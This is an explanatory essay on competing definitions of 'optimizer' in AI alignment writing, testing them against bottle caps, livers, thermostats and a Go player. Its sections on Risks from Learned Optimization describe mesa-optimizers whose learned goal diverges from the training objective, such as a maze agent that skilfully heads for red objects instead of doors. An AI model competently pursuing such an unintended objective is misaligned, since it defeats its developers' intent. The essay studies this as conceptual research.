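# What counts as an optimizer: the test cases behind AI alignment arguments

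## Three definitions of an optimizer, and why examples decide between them

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people intend. Much of the writing in the field relies on the word "optimizer", which roughly means something that pushes the world towards a particular kind of result. Writers agree on little beyond that, and they tend to explain the word with examples. Humans and chess engines are optimizers, while bottle caps are not. Writers disagree about thermostats, markets and natural selection, and several arguments about the dangers of AI depend on whether these count.

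*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) says that a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle. In the paper's account, the optimizer is the person who looked through possible tools for one that would hold water. A few pages later, the paper says we can think of biological evolution as an optimizer that produced human brains. A newcomer may find these verdicts hard to reconcile, since neither a bottle cap nor evolution has a mind, and both leave the world in a state it would otherwise not be in. If having such an effect is enough to make something an optimizer, the cap should count; otherwise, evolution must have something the cap lacks. One possible answer is that evolution tries out many variants while a cap tries out nothing, but each answer is the beginning of a definition, and different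 answers lead to different definitions.

### Why alignment writers need the word

To build a modern AI system, engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and choose a measure of error. They then train the network. In the standard method, gradient descent, a computer repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the error. The resulting network does well on its training examples, but the engineers have not specified how it should do so.

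Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the purpose for which training shaped a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. Every trained network has a purpose, but whether it has a goal depends on how it works internally. It might contain only a very large set of rules of thumb, or it might plan. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a reason why training could favour planning. When the inputs vary widely, searching for a good answer can work better than memorizing one for every situation.

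The difference shows when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. In training, all the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same rewards, so nothing in training favours the one over the other. Now put the program in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the doors. It may also make its way, with all its skill intact, to the red objects. A program that simply got lost in the new maze would be a nuisance. One that keeps its competence and spends it on the wrong thing is what these writers fear, and in a footnote Hubinger and colleagues describe their ultimate worry as optimization towards an objective that is coherent but unsafe. (An objective is whatever quantity or ranking scores the options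 or outcomes.)

Whether capable AI will fail in this way is an open empirical question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes between them. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, though in several of them variance made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. Because the measure is a proportion, it can rise even while both kinds of error fall, so the finding does not remove the worry about unintended goals. It does show why people want to know which systems are optimizers, because random failures call for different precautions from failures in a consistent direction.

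### The outcome definition

One way to recognize an optimizer is by its effects. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* describes a detached observer who watches people read a manual, drive to a shop and return with an oddly shaped piece of metal. The observer knows nothing about tractors and doesn't realize that these people are repairing one, so their actions seem unremarkable. Some time later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. That much corn is unlikely to grow in one place by itself, which suggests that somebody was aiming at something.

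Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, turned this thought into a number. The measure in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs two ingredients: a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way to say how large a set of outcomes is. Where there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. Then

optimization in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

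*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a system that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good as the one it reached, so the system has achieved 2 bits. Each further bit halves that fraction, so an outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. One can also read the number as how surprised someone would be by the result if they had assumed nothing was steering it.

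That reading shows how much the measure depends on the baseline. Counting outcomes assumes they were all equally likely beforehand. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead allows a default distribution, which may represent what we expect to happen if nobody acts. Suppose there was a 50% chance that one of the top two of the eight outcomes would have happened anyway. Then a system that reaches the second best has achieved 1 bit, whereas plain counting gave it 2.

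The preference ordering causes more trouble, because we can invent one to fit any outcome. Thirty coin flips produce one particular string out of about a billion. If we invent a mind that ranks this string above all the others, the coin has achieved 30 bits of optimization by that mind's preferences. Yudkowsky answers that describing what a system wants must shorten our description of what happens, even after we count the words needed to say what it wants. He also requires that no better description be available that leaves wants out. A coin that always lands heads does not "want" to land heads, because "it always lands heads" covers everything there is to predict. Optimization becomes the better explanation when we can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it.

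Yudkowsky says these extra conditions concern the observer's knowledge more than the physics. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as a set of moving parts would not need to treat the human as wanting anything. On his full account, what counts as an optimizer therefore depends partly on the observer. Critics usually target a simpler version without the conditions, referred to from here on as "the outcome definition." Under this definition, a system optimizes to the extent that results rank higher on some preference ordering than they would by chance or without the system.

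Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also questioned the score. One compared a climber who walks up the only hill in a landscape with another who finds the highest of many peaks. If the landscapes are equally large and the summits equally rare, both climbers get the same score, although the second task looks much harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure effort. Another reader pointed out that a high score need not be evidence of an optimizer. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would count against there being one, even though such a result had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without one.

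### The convergence definition

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed defining optimization by how a whole physical system behaves over time, without using a preference ordering. A system is an "optimizing system" if it tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a smaller set within it, the target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The definition doesn't require identifying which part of the system is doing the optimizing.

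His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and minimizes the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. At each step, the program calculates the objective's slope at x, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the first step raises the estimate to 1.004. After somewhat more than a thousand steps, the estimate settles at 1.41421356.

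If we interrupt the program halfway and overwrite the estimate with 3, where the slope is 84, the next step lowers the estimate to 2.916 and the program continues to the same answer as before. Most software doesn't recover this way. Overwriting a variable while a web server is using it, for example, will probably produce a wrong page or a crash.

Flint slightly overstates his program's ability to recover when he assumes it can do so from any number the computer can store. An estimate of −1 leads to *minus* the square root of two. An estimate of 0 stays at 0, because the slope there is zero, and an estimate of 100 makes the steps so large that the estimates diverge towards infinity. These failures don't undermine the definition, which requires recovery only from within some basin larger than the target, but they show that a basin's limits can be easy to overlook.

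A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. The basin is everywhere in the valley the ball could be placed, and the target is the bottom. A push while the ball is rolling won't stop it from ending up there, but replacing it with a cube will. Billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

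Many people will feel that a rolling ball is a poor optimizer, and Flint responds that optimization comes in degrees. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom creates a combined system that can cope with a fence across the slope, which gravity alone could not. He offers three scales for comparing systems like these.

Robustness depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. The ball tolerates changes in position and speed but little else. A tree tolerates the loss of leaves and branches, and some trees grow a new trunk after being felled.

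Duality is the extent to which one can tell the part of a system that optimizes from the part it works on. The division is clear when a robot moves a vase, but a growing tree has no such division. The robot-and-vase system is typically fragile on the robot's side, since the robot adapts if the vase is moved, but cutting a wire in the robot stops everything.

Retargetability, the last of the scales, measures how small a change can make the system pursue a different end equally well. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase to a different table. Making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the genetic code in all of its cells. Getting the ball to settle somewhere else would more or less require digging another valley.

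Flint's definition has its own difficulties, mostly because of the target set. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible has no set of final states to arrive at, since at any speed they would prefer to go faster. A very capable machine whose only goal is to keep a chess position undisturbed, and which stops pursuing that goal once somebody disturbs it, starts out in its target and has no wider basin to return from. Both seem to be optimizers if anything is. The definition also counts a metal bar that is hot at one end, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting point, but few people want to call the bar an optimizer. One can exclude it by calling an even temperature an uninteresting target, but then the definition again depends on the observer's sense of what is interesting, which it seemed to avoid.

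### The search definition

For Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". They insist that this depends on the algorithm the system physically runs, and that it can't be determined from a record of inputs and outputs. A planning program qualifies because it searches through possible plans for ones that do well. Gradient descent also qualifies, since it searches through possible parameters. A network that classifies images generally doesn't qualify, although optimization produced it.

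*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a reason to distrust behaviour as a test for optimizers. Any system, even a brick, behaves in a way that maximizes some objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Because such an objective exists for every system and predicts nothing, finding one tells us nothing about the system. But if a system really does select its outputs by an objective, its behaviour is more likely to look like a coherent attempt to move things in one direction.

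The definition matters to AI because search can occur on two levels. A base optimizer is a process that selects a system by some objective; in machine learning it is usually gradient descent. If the selected system also searches, by an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). In the maze, the base objective was to reach doors, and a mesa-optimizer produced by the training might have the objective of reaching red things. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the training process happened to find that did well in training, and it drives the system's behavior once training is over. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of closing the gap between these two objectives inner alignment. They distinguish it from outer alignment, the older problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers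 want. In their example from outside machine learning, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer as the whole network, when the algorithm it runs is a search. The paper warns against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a separate agent inside the network.

This definition is about search, but the fear behind it is that a system will coherently pursue a bad objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search brings enough structure to expect coherent objectives, though they say in the same footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network could conceivably pursue a single objective persistently without searching, or search constantly for small things without pursuing any overall objective.

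The three definitions overlap a lot, but they classify even some simple systems differently. The last program in the table finds the square root of two directly, by solving algebraically for the point where the slope of the objective is zero.

| System | Outcome definition | Convergence definition | Search definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling in a valley | Yes, if lower counts as better | Yes, weakly | No |
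| Square root of two by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Square root of two by algebra | Yes | No, as there is no running estimate to disturb | Doubtful: it has an objective but tries no candidates |

### How examples test a definition

"Optimizer" has no single correct meaning that people can look up, so they test these definitions against examples. A paradigm case is an example that any acceptable definition has to include. Human beings are a paradigm case of an "agent", a word most of these writers use more narrowly than "optimizer", for systems that act for goals of their own. If a definition of "agent" excluded a woman building a house, readers would reject the definition rather than conclude that she wasn't an agent.

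A foil is an example that any acceptable definition has to exclude. A good foil nearly qualifies as an optimizer, since excluding something like the number seven is easy. The bottle cap is a good foil because it satisfies the outcome definition. Daniel Filan, who made the example well known, paired it with a person's liver, without which that person's bank balance would be lower.

A prototype is different from a paradigm case, though people often confuse the two. The idea comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who studied how people sort everyday things. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she asked 209 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well items fitted their idea of a category such as fruit, furniture or bird. She explained in the instructions that some dogs are doggier than others, a retriever more so than a Pekinese. The study used ten categories, with 50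 to 60 items in each. When she split the students at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the top-rated item the best possible score.

People agree on how good an example of a category something is, even when they disagree about what belongs to the category, as Rosch stresses in *Principles of Categorization*. In *Natural categories*, a study with Princeton undergraduates, everyone agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and often contradicted the answers they had given in an earlier session. A result in *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) may be part of the explanation. It found that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members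 of other categories. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because it has nearly all the attributes people associate with birds.

Rosch studied familiar, concrete categories, and "optimizer" is neither familiar nor concrete, so it is a guess that it works in the same way. Still, people in the field talk as if it had better and worse members. In the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a respondent writes that exact definitions are "kind of an open research question", and that things are more optimizer-like the more reliably they reach a target from any start and past any obstacle. A raw language model, one that has only learned to continue text, ranks lower than the Go program AlphaGo, because it does radically different things after different prompts, while AlphaGo always plays to win. Rosch cautions that "the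 prototype" is only a convenient way of speaking about such gradings, not a thing in its own right. The gradings describe how people judge, whereas calling something a paradigm case means deciding that a definition must fit it. Typical birds fly but penguins don't, so what is true of a category's typical members need not be true of the rest, though it is natural to expect it to be.

Equivocation is the error of using a word in one sense in a premise and in another sense in the conclusion. Aristotle discussed fallacies of this family in his *Sophistical Refutations*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A made-up argument shows the error: the square-root program is an optimizer, because it gets back on course after interference; optimizers protect themselves against interference; therefore the square-root program protects itself against interference. The first premise is true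 under the convergence definition, and the second may be true of some machines that plan and act in the world. But the conclusion is false, because the program does nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer. The essay *Two senses of “optimizer”* draws a similar distinction, between systems whose target is inside the computer and systems whose target is in the world outside, and argues that they differ in kind, not just in where the target is.

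When a definition misclassifies an example, one can keep the definition and accept the result, or revise the definition. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, does something like the first with the ball in the valley. It counts the ball as optimization and uses "agent" for the kind of optimization process that seems especially dangerous. Revising the definition is more common, and the bottle cap has prompted two revisions that exclude it. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search, and Flint requires a return to the target after a disturbance.

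But they disagree about trees. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system, and a rather impressive one. Hubinger and colleagues mention plants as organisms that are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. They can agree about the bottle cap and still disagree about trees because many definitions exclude a bottle cap, and those definitions differ according to the other examples behind them. Flint worked from trees, balls and teams of builders, while Hubinger and colleagues worked from planning programs and learning algorithms. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* observes that evolution has no target written down anywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues could hardly have written "explicitly represented" if they had started from evolution.

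## The bottle cap: a useful effect without any pursuit

In a short 2018 post about bottle caps, Daniel Filan worried that people might write code containing an optimizer without noticing. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward, to find a controller, a network that turns observations into actions. Without their knowledge, the controller might be what Hubinger and colleagues later called a mesa-optimizer and, once deployed, could steer the world toward unwelcome outcomes. Filan therefore wanted a definition of optimization that people could apply by reading an algorithm before running it.

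The definitions Filan knew of didn't allow this. One of them defines an optimizer as a system whose behaviour we can't usefully predict from its mechanism but can predict by assuming that it nearly maximizes something. Filan objects that this definition fails once we have the source code, because we can then work out the behaviour mechanically. He argues mainly against the outcome definition, versions of which he finds in Yudkowsky and in the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. The bottle cap is his first counterexample, and he thanks Abram Demski for thinking of it in a conversation.

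### What the cap and the liver score

Water in an open bottle tends to evaporate or get spilled. Suppose that 1 in 8 uncapped bottles would still hold their water after a week, and that we rank "water still there" above "water gone". A capped bottle keeps its water, which had a 1 in 8 chance of happening without the cap, so the cap scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

The score can also change while the cap stays the same. In a rucksack, perhaps only 1 in 1,024 open bottles would keep its water for a week, so the cap scores 10 bits there. In Filan's view, the cap isn't optimizing anything in either place. It is a rigid object, and the optimizer was whoever designed it because they wanted water to stay in bottles.

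Filan concedes that this isn't a very compelling counterexample. Yudkowsky's full account already excludes the cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions wanting. But Filan is uncomfortable excluding it on those grounds. He thinks a program that optimizes imperfectly, in complicated ways, should still count as an optimizer even if its source code makes every step easy to predict.

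One commenter took the opposite view, that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand what they are looking at. The commenter argued that bubbles in boiling water appear, grow, split, merge and vanish much as bacteria do, but don't strike us as alive because we know the physics and can make more by turning on the stove. Filan answered with the UCB algorithm, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. He said he can understand the physical workings of a machine that runs UCB and can reproduce the machine at will, but UCB still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm.

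Filan's second counterexample, his liver, avoids the problem with simplicity because a liver is hard to describe. If his liver vanished or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine his liver doing anything that would make him much richer. So if we rank everything his liver might do by the resulting income, what it actually does comes near the top. The outcome definition therefore gives the liver a high score for optimizing his bank balance, which is absurd. It seems more accurate to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

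Filan later explained that he regards the liver as an optimizer, since it does various jobs reliably and helps keep conditions in the body steady. He denies only that it optimizes his *income*. A definition could therefore correctly exclude the bottle cap as an optimizer and still wrongly count the liver as an optimizer of income, or the reverse.

Some readers tried to save the outcome definition by adding a condition. One pointed out that a designer produced the cap and evolution produced the liver, and suggested that a high score shows only that something is "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. (There would be no Holiday Inns without a crust.) Another reader suggested crediting the liver with its more direct effect, on health, through which it affects the bank balance. But a thing's most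 direct effects are the exact physical changes it causes, and everything is perfect at causing those. The reader therefore added a penalty for complicated descriptions, and then noticed that people differ in what they find complicated. "It optimizes health" may be the best short description for most of us, while a medical scientist finds a list of the liver's chemical jobs just as simple and more accurate.

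### Looking inside, or looking at the whole

Hubinger and colleagues reused Filan's bottle cap example and concluded that the cap isn't an optimizer because nothing inside it searches. By the same test, if nothing in the liver compares options, it doesn't optimize anyone's income or anything else, which is a stricter verdict than Filan's own. The test is easy to apply to a piece of moulded plastic but much harder to apply to a large neural network, where someone would first have to recognize a search among the parameters.

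In *The ground of optimization*, Flint treats the bottle, the cap and the water as one system. The target and the basin are both the set of arrangements in which all the water is inside the bottle. The convergence definition requires a system to move from a larger set into a smaller one, and this system doesn't. The water stays where it was, just as the molecules of a rock on a beach stay bound to each other. Flint adds that a water molecule taken out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in, though he regards this as the same point in other words.

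One reader's objection shows that this isn't quite the same point. We could start with every arrangement of the water in a sealed room, inside the bottle or out, instead of only those with the water inside. The target is then smaller than the starting set. Now imagine a special cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but never out. Every molecule in the room will eventually hit the cap and go in, so this bottle is an optimizing system. (Physics rules out such a cap unless something powers it, but that doesn't matter here.) With an ordinary cap, the molecules outside stay outside. The reader recommends starting with a set larger than the target and checking whether the system moves into the target. By this test, Flint is still right that the bottle with an ordinary cap isn't an optimizing system, but only because water outside the bottle doesn't go back in.

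The verdict also applies only to the water. Another reader noticed that a bottle cap springs back into shape after a slight squeeze. The cap has a larger set of possible shapes, a smaller target set and a tendency to recover from disturbance, which is enough to meet the convergence definition. By that definition, the field's favourite example of a non-optimizer is an optimizing system, though an uninteresting one.

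Flint sets aside the question about the liver and proposes to drop the concept of an optimizer and ask only about whole systems. He agrees that a person trying to make money, together with the economy, forms an optimizing system, since the person can get past a fair range of obstacles. But he thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of that system does the optimizing. A car won't move without its fuel pump, yet nobody asks whether the pump is the true "engine of locomotion", or whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

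This rules out the liver, but it makes Filan's original worry harder to state. The controller he had in mind is a part, and its engineers want to know about that part before they connect it to anything. One reader of Flint's essay proposed a way to classify parts: an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. But by that definition a liver solves the task of making money, because putting one back into someone who lacks one turns the whole into a system that optimizes for money. The reader had noticed a similar problem with accounting software, which forms a system for producing correct accounts once a human uses it, and suggested requiring that the system also withstand changes in what the human does. That would probably exclude the liver too, because a healthy liver won't make someone rich if they stop trying to earn money.

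### A guarded chess set, a black hole and some spare dimensions

The convergence definition excludes the cap because the cap's target is as large as its basin. For the same reason, it excludes a machine that guards a chess position only until somebody disturbs the position, even though such a machine might lock the doors and reinforce the building.

A defender of the definition could include the rest of the room in the description. The state "cat next to the board" would then be outside the target, and the system would move from it to "cat shut out", which is more than a bottle cap does for its water. This seems to work, but whoever applies the definition has to know where to look for the movement, and they will look there because they already believe that the machine is an optimizer.

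The reader who raised the chess set and others preferred to replace the target set with a utility function, which assigns a number to each state, and to ask whether that number keeps rising despite disturbances. Flint first responded that every system would then qualify, because one can always invent an ordering that fits. He called requiring a compact ordering "quite dicey". A reader disagreed, giving the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If the rock is moved out of the box, nothing else happens. Only a utility function that ranks all states equally would fit, and one can rule that out just as Flint rules out a target set that contains everything. Flint accepted this and came to think that a version with an ordering might be possible, but it would need a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains where the system goes, with the rock scoring zero. He asked whether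 anyone knew of such a measure.

Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample in the other direction. A big black hole placed in the middle of a galaxy may turn the galaxy into a system that converges on an even bigger black hole. Flint agreed that this qualifies under his definition, as would a large planet that draws in smaller ones. He compared the black hole to the ball in the valley because it doesn't respond to obstacles in any meaningful way, and concluded that his was not yet a good definition of agency.

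A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* goes further and argues that its definition omits learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we leave that out and worry about optimization in general, we have to include runaway global warming and pandemics, because bacteria "optimize" for infection. These are real dangers, but they need very different solutions than AI does.

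Another group of objections concerns the list of possible configurations, which we have to choose before we can compare the size of the basin with that of the target. A program that repeatedly sets an 8-bit variable to 0 reduces 256 possible values to one. If the variable is 64 bits long, the program reduces about 18 billion billion values to one, though its task is no harder. More generally, we can add any number of dummy dimensions to any system and have each go to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as we like while the target stays the same size, so any such system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer under the convergence definition.

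Requiring the simplest adequate description does not settle the matter, because observers with different starting assumptions will disagree about which one that is. The reader who raised the problem hoped that their answers would at least stay within a fixed margin of each other, but thought this might well be impossible. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, has a similar property, since changing the programming language changes the answer by a limited amount.

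Counting arrangements of atoms to avoid the choice makes matters worse. In a sealed chamber, entropy tends to increase, which roughly means that the chamber moves into conditions its atoms can form in more ways. If the chamber is filled with soil, air and fungal spores, a mushroom grows. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, a growing mushroom should be one too. But the atoms can form the chamber with the mushroom in vastly more ways than the chamber without it, so the supposed target is the larger set. To make it the smaller one, we have to group the arrangements by features that matter to us, such as whether there is a mushroom.

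The boundary of the system also matters. Flint's satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a push, but air drag is slowly bringing it down. If we take "a pile of junk on the Earth's surface" as the target, the satellite is an optimizing system much like the ball in the valley. If we then add thrusters to hold its orbit, we can treat them as part of a system that converges on the orbit or as a disturbance to a system that converges on the junk, depending on where we draw the boundary.

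### A cleverer cap

A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, dedicated to staying on its bottle and equipped with manufacturing arms, that we could never remove. An ordinary cap has the same effect but in far fewer circumstances, and the commenter distinguishes it from a genuine optimizer on that basis. If so, the difference is one of degree, and a series of slightly more resourceful caps could connect the two.

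Someone else asked how to count circumstances. In many realistic situations, a boulder does better than a human being at, for example, staying where it is. Flint's convergence definition excludes the boulder, because a boulder moved by a flood doesn't go back. But the machine that guards the chess set doesn't restore anything either, so the definition also excludes the machine unless we redescribe the room. If we count circumstances instead, the machine qualifies, but the boulder may too.

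A different suggestion handles both by requiring an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two ways to act on it, and connect its sensing to its actions so that some objective tends to increase. The cap senses nothing and has only one way to behave. The liver senses blood, which indicates very little about a bank balance. The machine senses the chess set and acts on what it senses, and the boulder does neither. It is hard to decide what counts as having a way to act. A bubble in boiling water moves towards lower pressure, and one could say that it had the "option" of moving elsewhere. The suggestion's author was content to leave such cases fuzzy.

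### The Go master behind the chair

The cap and the liver score well without optimizing the thing in question. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes someone who does optimize and scores badly. Filan models the case on a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In one version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activated, so she seems responsible for the killing even though she couldn't have avoided it.

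In Filan's version, he plays Go well by imagining what various moves would lead to and choosing those that make a win more likely. He doesn't know that Shin Jinseo, one of the best players in the world, is standing behind him. If Filan vanished or began to play terribly, Shin would take over and do even better. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, so the outcome definition seems to imply that he is optimizing to lose.

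Suppose Shin would win this game 95 times in 100. If Filan wins it himself, he has reached an outcome that had a 95% chance without him, so he scores about 0.07 bits, compared with 3 for the bottle cap. His score is this low because the baseline is what would happen without him. If we ignore Shin and compare Filan's win with all the ways the game could have gone, he gets a respectable score. The case therefore counts against the version of the outcome definition that compares the world with and without the system, but has little bearing on Yudkowsky's original counting measure.

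Filan's game is no problem for the search definition, since he is comparing moves no matter who stands behind him. Filan thinks Flint's definition also gives the right answer, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker than he is. That may be too generous, because Flint's definition applies to the whole room. The room converges on a win for Filan's side, partly because of Shin, and Flint's argument about the liver implies that we shouldn't then ask which of the two men is optimizing.

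One reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* disputes the case itself. Filan optimized poorly if he wanted only a win for his side, because he should have let Shin play, but he optimized well if he wanted to win by himself or to have fun. The reply requires that the goals we attribute to people be simple, since otherwise everyone would be a perfect optimizer of whatever they happen to do.

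But Filan didn't know that Shin was there, and the reply acknowledges that mistakes are a problem. Suppose Alice, who loves paintings, has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, so she presses it regularly, but it actually destroys paintings. If we judge by results, her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid that conclusion, we have to ask what pressing the button would achieve in each world that fits her evidence, and how likely each world is. If we use our own probabilities, anyone who starts from different ones will look silly to us. If we use hers, we must first work out what they are and what concepts she thinks in, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

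### Filan's own verdict

Filan later reviewed his own post about the bottle cap and still endorsed it. He described the view behind it as being that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He had hoped for a definition that avoids his counterexamples and lets people determine from a controller's mechanism whether it is an optimizer. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one. He also didn't think the post had started a fruitful public conversation, and thought its value, if any, was in changing how other people think about optimization.

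Flint's definition doesn't meet that demand, since it concerns how a whole system behaves over time. The search definition comes closer, because it says what to look for inside a system, though not how to find it. Later posts that link to *The ground of optimization* include *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), *Discovering Agents* (2022) and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). The last title refers to the question of whether anything that behaves like an agent also has the internal structure of one, which Scott Garrabrant had posed and a reader raised under Flint's essay. If so, we can learn a good deal about what is inside a system by watching what it does, and the choice between Flint's repair and that of Hubinger and colleagues matters less. The title suggests that people were still working out how to state the question precisely in 2024.

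## The thermostat: a goal that can be reset by turning a dial

A room thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. The simple one John McCarthy describes in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and leaves it as it is in between.

With the dial at 20 degrees on a cold day, the temperature moves between 19 and 21 because the heater comes on at 19 and goes off at 21. The gap between the two switching points stops the heater from clicking on and off every few seconds. If somebody opens a window for ten minutes and the room drops to 15, the heater comes on at 19 on the way down and runs until the room is back at 21. The thermostat uses only the current temperature and, between 19 and 21, whether the heater is already on, and has no information about the window.

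The thermostat is a harder case than the bottle cap because it passes the test of sensing and acting, which the cap failed. It senses something and can respond in two ways.

### Under the three definitions

Under the convergence definition, the heated room is an optimizing system. Its target is the band from 19 to 21 degrees, and its basin contains every temperature from which the heater can return the room to that band. The basin is limited because the heater may be too weak for a very cold night, and a thermostat that controls only a heater can only keep it off on a hot afternoon.

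A room can recover from some disturbances without a thermostat. If its heater is stuck at constant power, the room settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. If that temperature happens to be 20 degrees, the room returns to 20 after someone airs it. But if the weather turns 5 degrees colder and stays that way, the room with the stuck heater ends up roughly 5 degrees colder, while the thermostat runs its heater for longer and keeps the room where it was. Both rooms qualify, but the one with the thermostat is more robust.

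To apply the outcome definition, we can rank temperatures by how close they are to 20 degrees. Suppose an unheated room would be equally likely to have any temperature in a range 32 degrees wide. A thermostat that holds the room within a one-degree band has reached the best 1/32 of the outcomes, so it scores −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits. McCarthy's thermostat allows a two-degree band, or 1/16 of the range, so it scores 4 bits.

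Under the search definition, the thermostat isn't an optimizer. Its dial is close to an explicitly represented objective, since its position sets the target temperature. But the thermostat has one fixed response to each reading and never compares what would happen with the heater on and with it off.

### The dial and the sensor

A thermostat ranks high on Flint's scale of retargetability because a tiny change gives it a different target. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 23, the room settles at 23 just as reliably.

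A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that one can also retarget a thermostat by tampering with its sensor. If the sensor reads 3 degrees too low and the dial stays at 20, the heater comes on when the room is at 22 and goes off at 24, as if someone had set the dial to 23. This also happens by accident. The instructions to an electric blanket, which McCarthy (1983) copied into his notes, warn against leaving the control on a window sill in a cold draught, because it will "think" that the whole room is cold and overheat the bed.

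Changes on the other side of the switch work differently. With a weaker heater, the room approaches the same temperature more slowly or never reaches it. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the room no longer has a target in any useful sense. Once the room falls to 19 degrees, the thermostat turns on the cooler and leaves it running as the room gets colder. The reader generalized that an agent is easier to redirect through its sensors than through the parts that carry out its actions.

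The faulty sensor also makes the thermostat's goal unclear. The goal may be a room at 20 degrees, in which case the thermostat fails because it has a false belief about the temperature, or it may be a sensor reading of 20, in which case the thermostat succeeds. Both descriptions predict the same switching. McCarthy would choose the first, since he recommends ascribing beliefs about the actual temperature when we want to consider errors in the thermometer. He and the philosopher John Searle disagreed about whether a thermostat has beliefs at all.

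### Three beliefs and a stuck valve

McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considers it legitimate to say that a machine has a belief when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying so is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

He then lists conditions for a good set of ascribed beliefs. The beliefs should be fairly consistent with each other. New beliefs should come from observation, communication or earlier beliefs. If we also ascribe goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. We should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to explain the behaviour, so a stone that never changes or does anything gets none.

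McCarthy ascribes only three beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it itself believes. We also don't need to credit it with understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language.

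McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He does so partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy. But he also sees a modest benefit when we think about thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs fit devices that measure temperature in different ways.

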